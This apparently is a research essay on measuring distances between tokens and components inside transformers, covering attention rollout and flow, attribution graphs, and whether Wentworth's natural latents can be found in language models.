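Take three tokens and two identical layers, with attention rows (1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Averaging with the identity changes the rows to (1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.8). Token 1 can then reach token 3's final vector by three routes:

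| Route from token 1 | Product of weights | Smallest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at token 1, then move to token 3 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Move to token 2, then to token 3 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Move to token 3, then stay | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All routes together | 0.12 | 0.25 |

From token 1 to token 3, rollout gives a weight of 0.12, flow gives 0.25, and the strongest single route carries 0.05. Negative logarithms turn these weights into distances, since weights that multiply along a route become lengths that add. The distance is then about 2.1 by rollout, 1.4 by flow and 3.0 by the strongest route. All three distances are one-way, and they obey the detour rule because a trip through one chosen node is only one of the available routes.

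Flow is related to Markov blankets. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow between two nodes equals the smallest total weight of edges that must be cut to separate them. Here, those edges have weights 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. Flow therefore measures the width of the narrowest boundary between two tokens, in units of attention weight rather than bits. This width is never zero, because softmax gives every permitted token a positive weight.

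To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token with a blank and measured the effect on the answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the three measures with input gradients in DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, where the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that neither test used relevance labels independent of the network. Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and flow would favour the first tokens in a decoder.

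### Why early tokens come to look close

That bias arises because token 1 can attend only to itself. A route traced backwards from a later token either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one at every layer, and once it reaches token 1 it stays there. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that in a network made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, rollout from every token converges to token 1 as depth grows. A sliding window slows the convergence but doesn't stop it.

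The paper also analyses the decay mask, with its penalty of $m$ per token. Over $t$ layers, the number of routes grows with separation while the weight of each one shrinks, and the total peaks at a separation of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With $m = 0.5$ and 32 layers, influence peaks about 49 tokens back. Doubling the depth doubles that separation. So even when a penalty makes every layer local, the whole network's influence doesn't fall steadily with token separation.

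Trained decoders don't collapse onto the first token, and the residual stream is one reason. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a weight $\lambda_t$ for each layer:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

In the three-token example, the choice of $\lambda$ changes token 1's share of token 3's final vector enormously:

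| Weight on attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual stream) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, with bounded weights, rollout collapses onto token 1 in the limit of infinite depth exactly when the $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity. Any fixed positive weight therefore leads to collapse. Real models have finitely many layers, so only the speed of collapse matters for them.

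The researchers estimated $\lambda_t$ from the size of each attention output relative to the residual stream, allowing for outputs that reinforce or cancel what the stream already contains. They compared rollout with gradients, which measure how strongly the predicted token's probability responds to each input token. The error was the average distance that influence would have to move to match the gradient profile, as a fraction of the context length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed weight of one half and 0.09 with the measured weights. The measured weights also predicted the direction of the change in all 24 tests that rescaled the attention outputs.

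Measured weights also stop rollout from changing when a model is padded with layers that do nothing, which is the kind of padding that makes layer counts fail the invariance test. Suppose we add a third layer to the three-token example, with the same attention pattern but an output of zero. The model behaves the same, but fixed-half rollout from token 1 to token 3 rises from 0.12 to 0.20. With measured weights, the new layer gets $\lambda = 0$, so rollout does not change.

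These results also bear on the dispute over what causes the U shape, in which models use the middle of a context least. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that the causal mask, the residual stream and position encodings together must produce it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither the mask nor the residual stream is enough by itself to force it, whereas *Lost in the Middle at Birth* asserts that it is inevitable. In small trained networks, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* found the U shape only when the training data favoured the first and last positions, so I think a purely architectural explanation is unlikely.

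### Many routes, limited room

In research on graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph, "over-squashing" refers to a problem that arises when many routes converge. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that information from a rapidly growing set of nodes has to fit into vectors of fixed size, so some of it gets distorted or lost.

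Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, applied this idea to decoders. Let $v_i$ be the input vector of token $i$ and $y_n$ the final vector of the last token. They show that

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\| \le C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar\alpha$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight of a step, rescaled for normalisation, plus 1 if the step stays at the same position. This is essentially rollout before the weights are made to sum to one. The proof treats normalisation as a constant and holds the attention pattern fixed.

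The bound gives path distances some theoretical support, because if all the routes between two tokens are weak, the influence must be weak. The influence can still be small even if the routes are strong, since their contributions may cancel or a later component may not read them.

The number of routes grows very quickly as tokens get further apart. In a 32-layer model, the last token's final vector can be reached by one route from that token's own input, 32 from the token before it, and about 1.1 billion from the token ten places back. This helps explain why Gemini 1.5, an older model, copied a single zero much more reliably from the start of a long string of ones than from the end. By about 300 digits, it began to miss the zero at the end. A hint to check carefully improved its answers considerably, so the number of routes can't be the whole explanation.

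Barbero and colleagues also describe a real loss of information. If two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token, their final vectors get arbitrarily close as the texts grow, provided the position signal fades as tokens get farther apart. In Gemma 7B, the gap between the vectors neared the limit of the computer's precision for strings of about 50 ones, but adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which sets no minimum gap between vectors. However, the loss depends on repetitive text, and the collision searches on ordinary text found nothing similar at normal precision.

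In over-squashing theory, one measure of distance for graphs with two-way edges is the commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back. Information between nodes with longer commute times is squashed more. But a causal mask makes the return trip impossible, so the commute time between two different tokens is infinite.

### Counting what the heads move

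A token's influence through an attention head depends on the vector the head copies from it as well as on its attention weight. Suppose a head gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and token 2 a weight of 0.2, but the vector it copies from token 1 has length 0.1 and the one from token 2 has length 2. Token 1 then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and token 2 one of length 0.4. Attention sinks are an extreme case, in which a token gets a large weight but contributes very little. A better edge weight has to include the vector the head writes.

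Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this by splitting each new vector $y$ into the vectors $z_j$ that add up to it. They score each part by its closeness to the whole:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

A part's importance is its share of the total proximity. Starting from the final vector, the method keeps every edge whose importance is above a threshold, then repeats this one step down until it reaches the input.

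Ferrando and Voita checked the result against two circuits that earlier researchers had found by patching GPT-2 Small. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other picks a year later than a given one. The routes included most of the same heads, along with general-purpose ones that patching had missed because the model uses them on both texts in a comparison. The method took 5 seconds on a task that took an automated patching method 8 minutes. The method also showed how much patching depends on the comparison text. When the comparison year ended in "01", the model still had to find a later year and used the same heads, but when it ended in "00", those heads became less important.

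Agreement with known circuits is weak validation, though, and this edge weight fails the invariance test. The bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which changes when the stream is rotated. For example, $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$ have importances of 0.75 and 0.25, but if both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the importances become 1 and 0. The score can also miss erasure. If parts of 3 and −1 along the same direction add up to 2, the −1 gets an importance of zero even though it removed a third of the other part.

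Attribution graphs go further by checking what a later component reads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs from a small number of active, mostly interpretable features. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which makes the interactions between features linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

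$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through several heads. The incoming edges of a feature then add up to its input. Rotating the stream doesn't affect these weights, provided the transcoder rotates with it.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. For individual graphs, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back in, so the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms could still differ. They therefore altered features in the original model and checked whether other features changed as the graph predicted. The changes mostly matched the predictions qualitatively. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for building such graphs, has been run on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

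### When a token directs attention elsewhere

A token can affect the output by changing where a head attends, even if it contributes no content. Freezing the attention pattern hides this effect. When the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" in an example from Ameisen and colleagues, "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph. They suspect it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

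In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split an attention score into a sum over pairs of features, which is possible because a head's query and key are both linear in the residual stream. They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge between two features. Because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, they place features at every layer and trace one step at a time.

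Their method explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt". Certain attention heads attend to the earlier name partly because a feature at that position marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed that feature only where these heads compute their attention scores, without changing the content the heads copy. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. A distance based only on copied content would miss this dependence.

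More recent tools follow the same approach. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that have separate nodes for attention, built with a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for the small subspaces in which a match between two tokens' features produces a high attention score.

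Patching can also separate these kinds of influence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extend edge attribution patching across positions. For a head that moves content from token 10 to token 40, they can change what the head copies by replacing the value vector at token 10, or change how strongly it attends to token 10 by replacing the key there or the query at token 40.

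Earlier automatic methods added up an edge's effects over all positions, so positive and negative effects could cancel. In GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John, this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to a different sample of the data changed 3.9%. On the task about years, circuits that distinguished positions matched the full model about as well as circuits that didn't, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The same edge can matter at one position and not at another, and a single distance between two components doesn't capture that difference.

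### One distance per prompt

Each of these graphs describes a single text. This is a problem for natural abstractions because mutual information is defined over a distribution of texts. On a single text, every vector has one fixed value, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. The Telephone theorem requires the same sequence of blankets $M_1, M_2, \dots$ for the whole distribution. If the boundary tokens differ between texts, $I(M_0; M_n)$ no longer compares the same variables.

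Researchers could study only texts with similar attention patterns, but this would also select for particular relationships between words, because the model computes those patterns from the content. Averaging the graph over many texts seems more promising, though the average can contain routes that no single text has. Suppose token 3 draws entirely on token 2 in half the texts, and token 2 draws entirely on token 1 in the other half. No text connects token 1 to token 3 through token 2, but the averaged weights give that route a strength of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

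Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this error was small. Averaging each layer before multiplying shifted the predicted influence by no more than 0.65% of the context length. But they tested only each position's total influence, and the error for particular pairs of words could be larger.

Averaging can make a distance more independent of the relationships between words, depending on what is averaged. For models with a decay mask, Herasimchyk and colleagues set all the content scores to zero and kept only the causal mask, the fixed penalties and the measured residual weights. This still predicted the influence profile well, with errors of 0.02 to 0.15 on one text collection. Such a distance is nearly independent of the relationships between words, but it is also the same for every text of a given length, so a verb's subject and an irrelevant noun in the same position get the same distance.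 The distance varies unevenly with token position, and the first few tokens are often closer than those in the middle.

For models with RoPE, removing the content would also remove the position signal, so the researchers averaged the actual contributions over a set of texts. That average depends on the texts, and the weights used to compute it depend on the training data. In the small models of Haggi-Mani and Rish, attention improved predictions only when dependence in the training sequences faded slowly. A distance averaged over trained attention patterns therefore partly measures where the data are correlated. If information appears to fall with that distance, the finding may be partly circular. Measuring the distance on one set of texts and the information on another would prevent overfitting, but both sets would still share the general correlations of language.

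Averaging by role instead of position keeps more of the content. Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence or the starting year, and combine the edges between the same two spans across texts. Someone has to choose the labels, and every text must have the same spans in the same order. When a language model chose the labels, the circuits improved if it first received scores showing which tokens most affected the answer. However, using these scores makes the distance depend partly on which tokens the model being studied relies on.

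The remaining option is to use only the weights, without prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with the "global weights" between transcoder features. The weights helped them study how a model adds small numbers, but were often harder to interpret than graphs for single prompts, because features that share directions can have large weights between them without interacting in practice. Global weights also don't include an attention pattern, so they can give a distance between features but not between tokens in a text.

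## Which construction can support a claim about natural abstractions in a model

Defining a natural latent requires dividing a system into parts, but it doesn't require a measure of distance between them. In a transformer, the result depends largely on which parts are chosen. If the parts are layers, the natural latent is the entire text. If they are coordinates of the residual stream, rotating the stream can replace one natural latent with another without changing the model's behavior. The most promising construction takes its parts from the text and looks for the shared variable in several separately trained models. It works only with limits on how complicated a translation between the models may be.

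### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, considers a system with observable parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which is something an observer uses to explain the parts without seeing it directly. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given $\Lambda$:

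$$P(X \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy, which means each part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) = 0$ for every $j$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

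Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors and measure them in bits. With two parts, the mediation error is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information the parts still share given $\Lambda$. The redundancy error is the largest $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains given a single part $X_j$.

Some systems have no good natural latent. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time share 0.53 bits of information. If $\Lambda$ is a constant, redundancy holds perfectly but the mediation error is 0.53 bits. If $\Lambda$ is the first bit, mediation holds perfectly but redundancy does not, because knowing only the second bit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that common value.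 These functions resemble the matching functions in the Telephone theorem, but there is no infinite limit here.

Distance doesn't appear in either condition, but it can make mediation easier to satisfy. In the telephone example, the perfectly copied bit is a poor natural latent for neighbouring messages, because they share another 0.53 bits of information through the noisy bit. For messages 20 steps apart, the mediation error is about 0.0001 bits.

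### The translation guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but use different latents to explain them, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof rests on an inequality. Let $\Lambda$ be any variable that mediates between the parts, and let $\Lambda'$ be any variable that each part roughly determines. Then

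$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

If each part alone determines $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda'$ belongs to the information they share. $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they share, so it must determine $\Lambda'$ too. Every mediator therefore contains the natural latent, and any two natural latents for the same parts carry the same information. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially screens itself off from $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

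An example shows the size of the errors. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results usually match, and knowing every flip in the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. The batches are independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

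The guarantee requires the agents to agree on how to divide what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require this. The proven error bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows. For example, the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, but treating the rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating each roll as a separate part.

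### Two layers as the parts

Let $X_1$ be the residual stream state after layer 3 and $X_2$ the state after layer 30. Because the map between them is injective on texts, each state determines the other. The whole layer 3 state is then a natural latent, since the two states are independent given it and it can be recovered from either one. No exact natural latent for these two states can be smaller, because by the translation theorem every one must carry the same information as the full state, and therefore the whole text.

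Allowing errors doesn't help. If $\Lambda$ is a summary computed from the text $T$, its mediation error is

$$I(h^{(3)}; h^{(30)} \mid \Lambda) = H(T \mid \Lambda)$$

which is the entropy of everything the summary leaves out. For texts with 1,000 bits of entropy, a 20-bit summary has an error of at least 980 bits. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, so the error would be the same for neighbouring layers as for layers at opposite ends of the model.

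Wentworth and Lorell describe a kind of Markov chain for which this approach works. If the chain preserves one component of its state and scrambles the rest, the preserved component is approximately a natural latent between the first state and a much later one. A forward pass doesn't scramble anything in this sense. One could count content as scrambled when a reader with limited computing power can't extract it, but the proof of their theorem relies on rules of Shannon information that don't hold for such readers.

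### Two passages as the parts

Passages thousands of tokens apart are a better choice, because the text fixes their positions and they share fewer details than adjacent passages. Their topic is an obvious candidate for a natural latent, because a reader can usually identify it from either passage and it explains why they share some vocabulary.

But the topic alone is rarely enough. If both passages mention a character whose name carries 10 bits beyond the topic, leaving the name out of the latent adds 10 bits to the mediation error. Including the name removes that error, and both passages reveal it. Looser connections are harder to handle. An event in the first passage may make an event in the second only somewhat more likely, as with the two bits that agree 90% of the time.

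Even a perfect natural latent over two passages may be a fact only about the text. To learn something about a model, we have to replace the passages with the states the model computes from them. If the model reads both passages in one run, the later states can depend on the earlier passage, and the last state almost always identifies the entire text. The later states then determine the earlier ones, and we get the same trivial result as with two layers.

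Running the model on each passage separately prevents this leak, but if the model is injective, the natural latents over the two states are then exactly those over the two passages. An injective model only re-encodes each passage, and re-encoding them separately doesn't change $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$ or $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. This would hold even if the model had random weights and had learned nothing about topics.

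Jenner, Lang and Chan raise the general problem that information theory alone can't express the idea that two minds have recognisably similar concepts. Wentworth agreed completely. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists the question of which representations are natural as an open problem.

A claim about natural abstractions in a model needs evidence that the model both encodes the abstraction and uses it. If two passages share a topic, a simple rule that reads the topic from the model's states on one passage should also work on its states on the other. Changing the part of the states that the rule reads should also change what the model writes next. A random network could contain the topic information too, but it would be unlikely to pass both tests.

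### Components and subspaces as the parts

A gear's rotation is a natural abstraction because we can infer it from many different patches of the metal. Similarly, a feature might be natural inside a model because many heads and MLPs write it, or because it appears in many subspaces of the residual stream. But the number of parts from which we can infer a feature depends on how we divide the model into parts.

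Exact information is also too permissive a measure for comparing subspaces. A model can receive only finitely many texts, so their last-token vectors are finitely many points, and projecting them onto a line in a random direction almost certainly keeps them all distinct. With unlimited precision, even a single random direction therefore identifies the text, and any two random directions carry the same information about it. Subspaces differ only in what a reader with limited precision or computing power can extract from them.

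Jenner, Lang and Chan object that all of Wentworth's definitions of natural abstraction depend on the variables used to describe the system. Adding copies of a variable, or merging several into one, can change what counts as a natural abstraction. For example, suppose we replace a neuron in an MLP with two identical ones, each with half the original output weights. The MLP computes the same function as before, but the neuron's activation is now a natural latent over the two copies.

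Rotating the stream can cause an even stranger change. Suppose two coordinates contain

$$x_1 = s + n_1, \qquad x_2 = s + n_2$$

where $s$ is 10 or −10, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are each 1 or −1, and all three are independent and equally likely to take either value. Both coordinates reveal $s$, and given $s$ they are independent, so $s$ is a natural latent. Now rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{2s + n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

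The coordinate $v$ no longer contains the signal $s$, so $s$ is no longer redundant. Both new coordinates reveal whether $n_1$ equals $n_2$, and they are independent given the answer. The natural latent is now a fact about the noise, even though rotating the model in this way does not change its behavior.

### Does physical locality settle the choice?

Wentworth answers the objection by arguing that physical locality gives the world a strongly preferred division into parts, and that an agent's senses wouldn't normally give it variables that mix distant patches of space. People can describe each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change the information the patches carry about one another.

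Jenner wasn't convinced, because physicists find the centre-of-mass description reasonable even though it blends distant variables. A series of local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that involves many variables.

Wentworth's reply also applies to some divisions of a transformer. Rotating the residual stream changes the vector at each token position without mixing positions, so positions behave like patches of space. The table shows how rotation affects other divisions.

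| Parts | Can rotating the stream change the natural latents? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | No | Later positions can contain the earlier text |
| Stream states at different layers | No | Each state determines the others |
| Outputs of heads and MLPs | No | Copying or merging components changes the result |
| Fixed groups of coordinates | Yes | Nothing in the architecture makes any grouping natural |
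| Subspaces defined by what components read or write | No | The subspaces can overlap |

The reply fails for coordinates. Coordinate 5 is no closer to coordinate 6 than to coordinate 600, and a rotation that mixes all the coordinates gives an equally valid description. Trained networks sometimes treat coordinates unequally. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites unusually large activations in individual neurons as indirect evidence that networks use neurons as a preferred basis. But a rotated copy of a transformer's stream would give the same predictions without that alignment, so the preference comes from training, not from the function the model computes.

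Directions defined by their effects avoid this problem because they rotate with the stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its word directions this way, using the average effect of a state on the model's later output. But these directions don't divide the stream cleanly into parts. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the word directions may span the entire stream, and the same vector can be built from them in many ways. Anthropic's researchers therefore define the workspace as the set of vectors that combine only a few word directions with no negative weights, and they call the exact limit on how many somewhat arbitrary. This definition can identify promising features, but it doesn't provide the separate parts that the definition of a natural latent requires.

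### Separately trained models

Another option is to run two models on the same text and treat their states as the two parts. If the models are injective, the exact answer is again trivial because each state identifies the text, so even two untrained networks would appear to have converged perfectly.

A better construction uses the models as Alice and Bob, with two passages or two regions of an image as the parts and variables inside the models as the latents. Suppose one model's variable is natural over those parts, and a second model makes the same predictions about them and has an internal variable that accounts for their connection. The translation theorem then implies that the second model's variable contains the first. This construction doesn't require defining a distance between layers or dividing up the residual stream.

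This construction bears directly on Wentworth's convergence claim, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Real models agree only approximately on their predictions. Language models don't come with a labelled variable that explains how two passages are connected, so researchers have to find one and test whether it mediates the connection. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, and that translation could be too complicated for anyone to find or for any component to compute.

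The evidence for simple translations is encouraging but limited. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging and grafting separate networks, and Huh and colleagues' 2024 argument that modern networks are converging on common representations. In 2025, Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between two Qwen 2.5 models. Linear maps are a much stricter kind of translation than the theorem requires, but both models came from one family, so shared training data and design choices could explain much of the match. A translation can rescale vectors, so the 2026 finding that the residual stream grows by very different amounts in different models isn't evidence against convergence.

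Shared data weakens nearly all evidence of this kind. Models learn mostly from text people wrote and photographs people took, so they may agree because they learned from similar samples of the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the sample, but people also chose those instruments and what to record with them. Low-level features are also weak evidence about concepts. Different vision models develop similar edge detectors, but edges are close to the best way to encode small patches of an image, so this similarity tells us little about whether models would converge on "dog" or "tree".

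How serious this is depends on the claim. If natural abstractions only need to be natural for systems that deal with the everyday human world, agreement between models trained on human data is relevant evidence. It is much weaker evidence that an abstraction is natural for every possible mind. A more informative experiment would train two models with different architectures on data with little overlap, then look for simple translations between them on inputs neither had seen.

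### Translations that are too powerful

Sutter and colleagues show that a comparison can go badly wrong when it allows any translation. They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's state so that each of the algorithm's intermediate values has its own section. They then replace one section with its value from another input, map the result back into the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

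The 2025 paper proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm matches every network, given five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

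Roughly speaking, the second assumption lets the map recover the input and compute whatever the algorithm would have stored. The third ensures that after an intervention the map can select a state that produces the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the analysis attributes to the network.

Experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on several tasks, one of which is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible nonlinear maps also found the algorithm in the smaller ones, and matched it perfectly to models with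 random weights.

Practical maps have limits. In a simpler task, which was to decide whether pairs of vectors were equal, one proposed algorithm just copied the first vector before calculating the answer. All the maps matched it only about half the time, probably because even the nonlinear one was too small. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular flexible map will succeed, and a failed match doesn't show that the information is missing.

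Restricting the map restores some of the test's value. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began, while linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. We can therefore learn something about the model from the fact that training makes a simple match possible, though the existence of a match alone shows little.

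The same control would help when comparing models. If a linear map translates between two trained models but not between two untrained ones, training has produced some similarity that injectivity doesn't explain. Linear maps match the way a transformer's components read the stream, but they aren't a neutral choice, because there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

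### Wentworth's experiments

Wentworth's most successful early test used a simulated system, not a neural network. It had 50,000 variables, each of which depended on random noise and a few neighbours in a two-dimensional layout. Predicting a neighbourhood of 129 variables from a distant one of 109 took at most seven summary variables, and probably only three. Two of these three were nearly the same when Wentworth predicted a different distant neighbourhood.

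Wentworth also tried a random network in which most variables were only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and were less consistent across viewpoints. A transformer's component graph is also densely connected, so it may have the same problem. The comparison is loose, though, because the simulated systems were linear, noisy and untrained.

The first attempt on a neural network used a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A few images that the network misclassified, or only just got right, dominated the results, and the effect Wentworth had expected mattered little.

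A small network that generated digits gave better results. Wentworth calculated how each part of an image responded to small changes in the generator's input vector. Non-adjacent parts of the image depended on the same few directions in that vector and were otherwise roughly independent. This is a local version of what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same image, they also roughly agreed on the directions in which it could vary.

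This experiment comes closest to the Alice-and-Bob construction. Its parts are regions of an image, where distance has a clear meaning, and it compares two models. But Wentworth described it as rough testing and noted that it reveals little about the networks' internals. Two networks can respond to images in the same way and still work very differently inside.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on a more ambitious project, trying to build an image editor that changed natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped that edits would correspond to human concepts, for example by moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little. Wentworth later judged the results to be about as good as those from the digit generator, but the goal was much harder.

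Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers should mostly study image models for now, because the aim is to understand patterns in the physical world and text is already a high-level description of it. Some researchers disagree, arguing that much of how networks learn should be the same for images and text. If Wentworth is right, a natural latent in a language model might reveal more about how people write than about the things they describe.

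The 2025 update describes a "mind-first" approach in which researchers would train networks on data from physical systems, work out how the networks represent those systems, and look for convergence across architectures and datasets. Wentworth considers this area wide open.

### Scale without a single distance

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the renormalization group and proposes a research programme for finding suitable scales inside networks. It uses the theory to work out what a trustworthy simplified description of a model would need, without claiming that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

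One requirement is a notion of locality, and Greenspan and colleagues write that in neural networks "'nearby' depends on context". For inputs, locality could mean neighbouring pixels or tokens. For data, it could come from a graph of how language is structured. For representations, it could come from a kernel, a function that scores how similarly the network represents two inputs. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, would combine several candidates, such as context length and layer order.

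Token positions have the advantage of existing before the model processes anything, whereas a kernel computed from activations depends on the relationships it is supposed to help explain. But rotating the residual stream doesn't change a kernel based on dot products between states, so it passes the invariance test that fixed coordinates fail.

Physics gives some reason to accept more than one notion of locality. The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, has two equivalent descriptions. A procedure that smooths out detail locally in one becomes nonlocal when translated into the other, although both lead to consistent large-scale results. The choice of variables can therefore change what counts as local without changing the large-scale behaviour. But Greenspan and colleagues warn that if the chosen notion of locality doesn't match how a model's parts interact, the simplified description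 may be impossible to interpret.

Their proposed test is called separation of scales. Researchers choose a behaviour to preserve, a simplified description of the model and an acceptable error. They then try to show that, given the simplified description, changing the details it leaves out can't affect the behaviour by more than that error. This resembles mediation, but it concerns interventions and a particular behaviour, so a detail can count as irrelevant even if it is perfectly recoverable from the state.

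That makes the test better suited to a network whose layers preserve the whole text. For example, a direction that reveals the third word of a prompt might have no effect on whether the model gives a dangerous answer, but it would be highly relevant if someone asked for the third word. Greenspan and colleagues accept that relevance depends on what one measures. They expect rigorous guarantees to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions.
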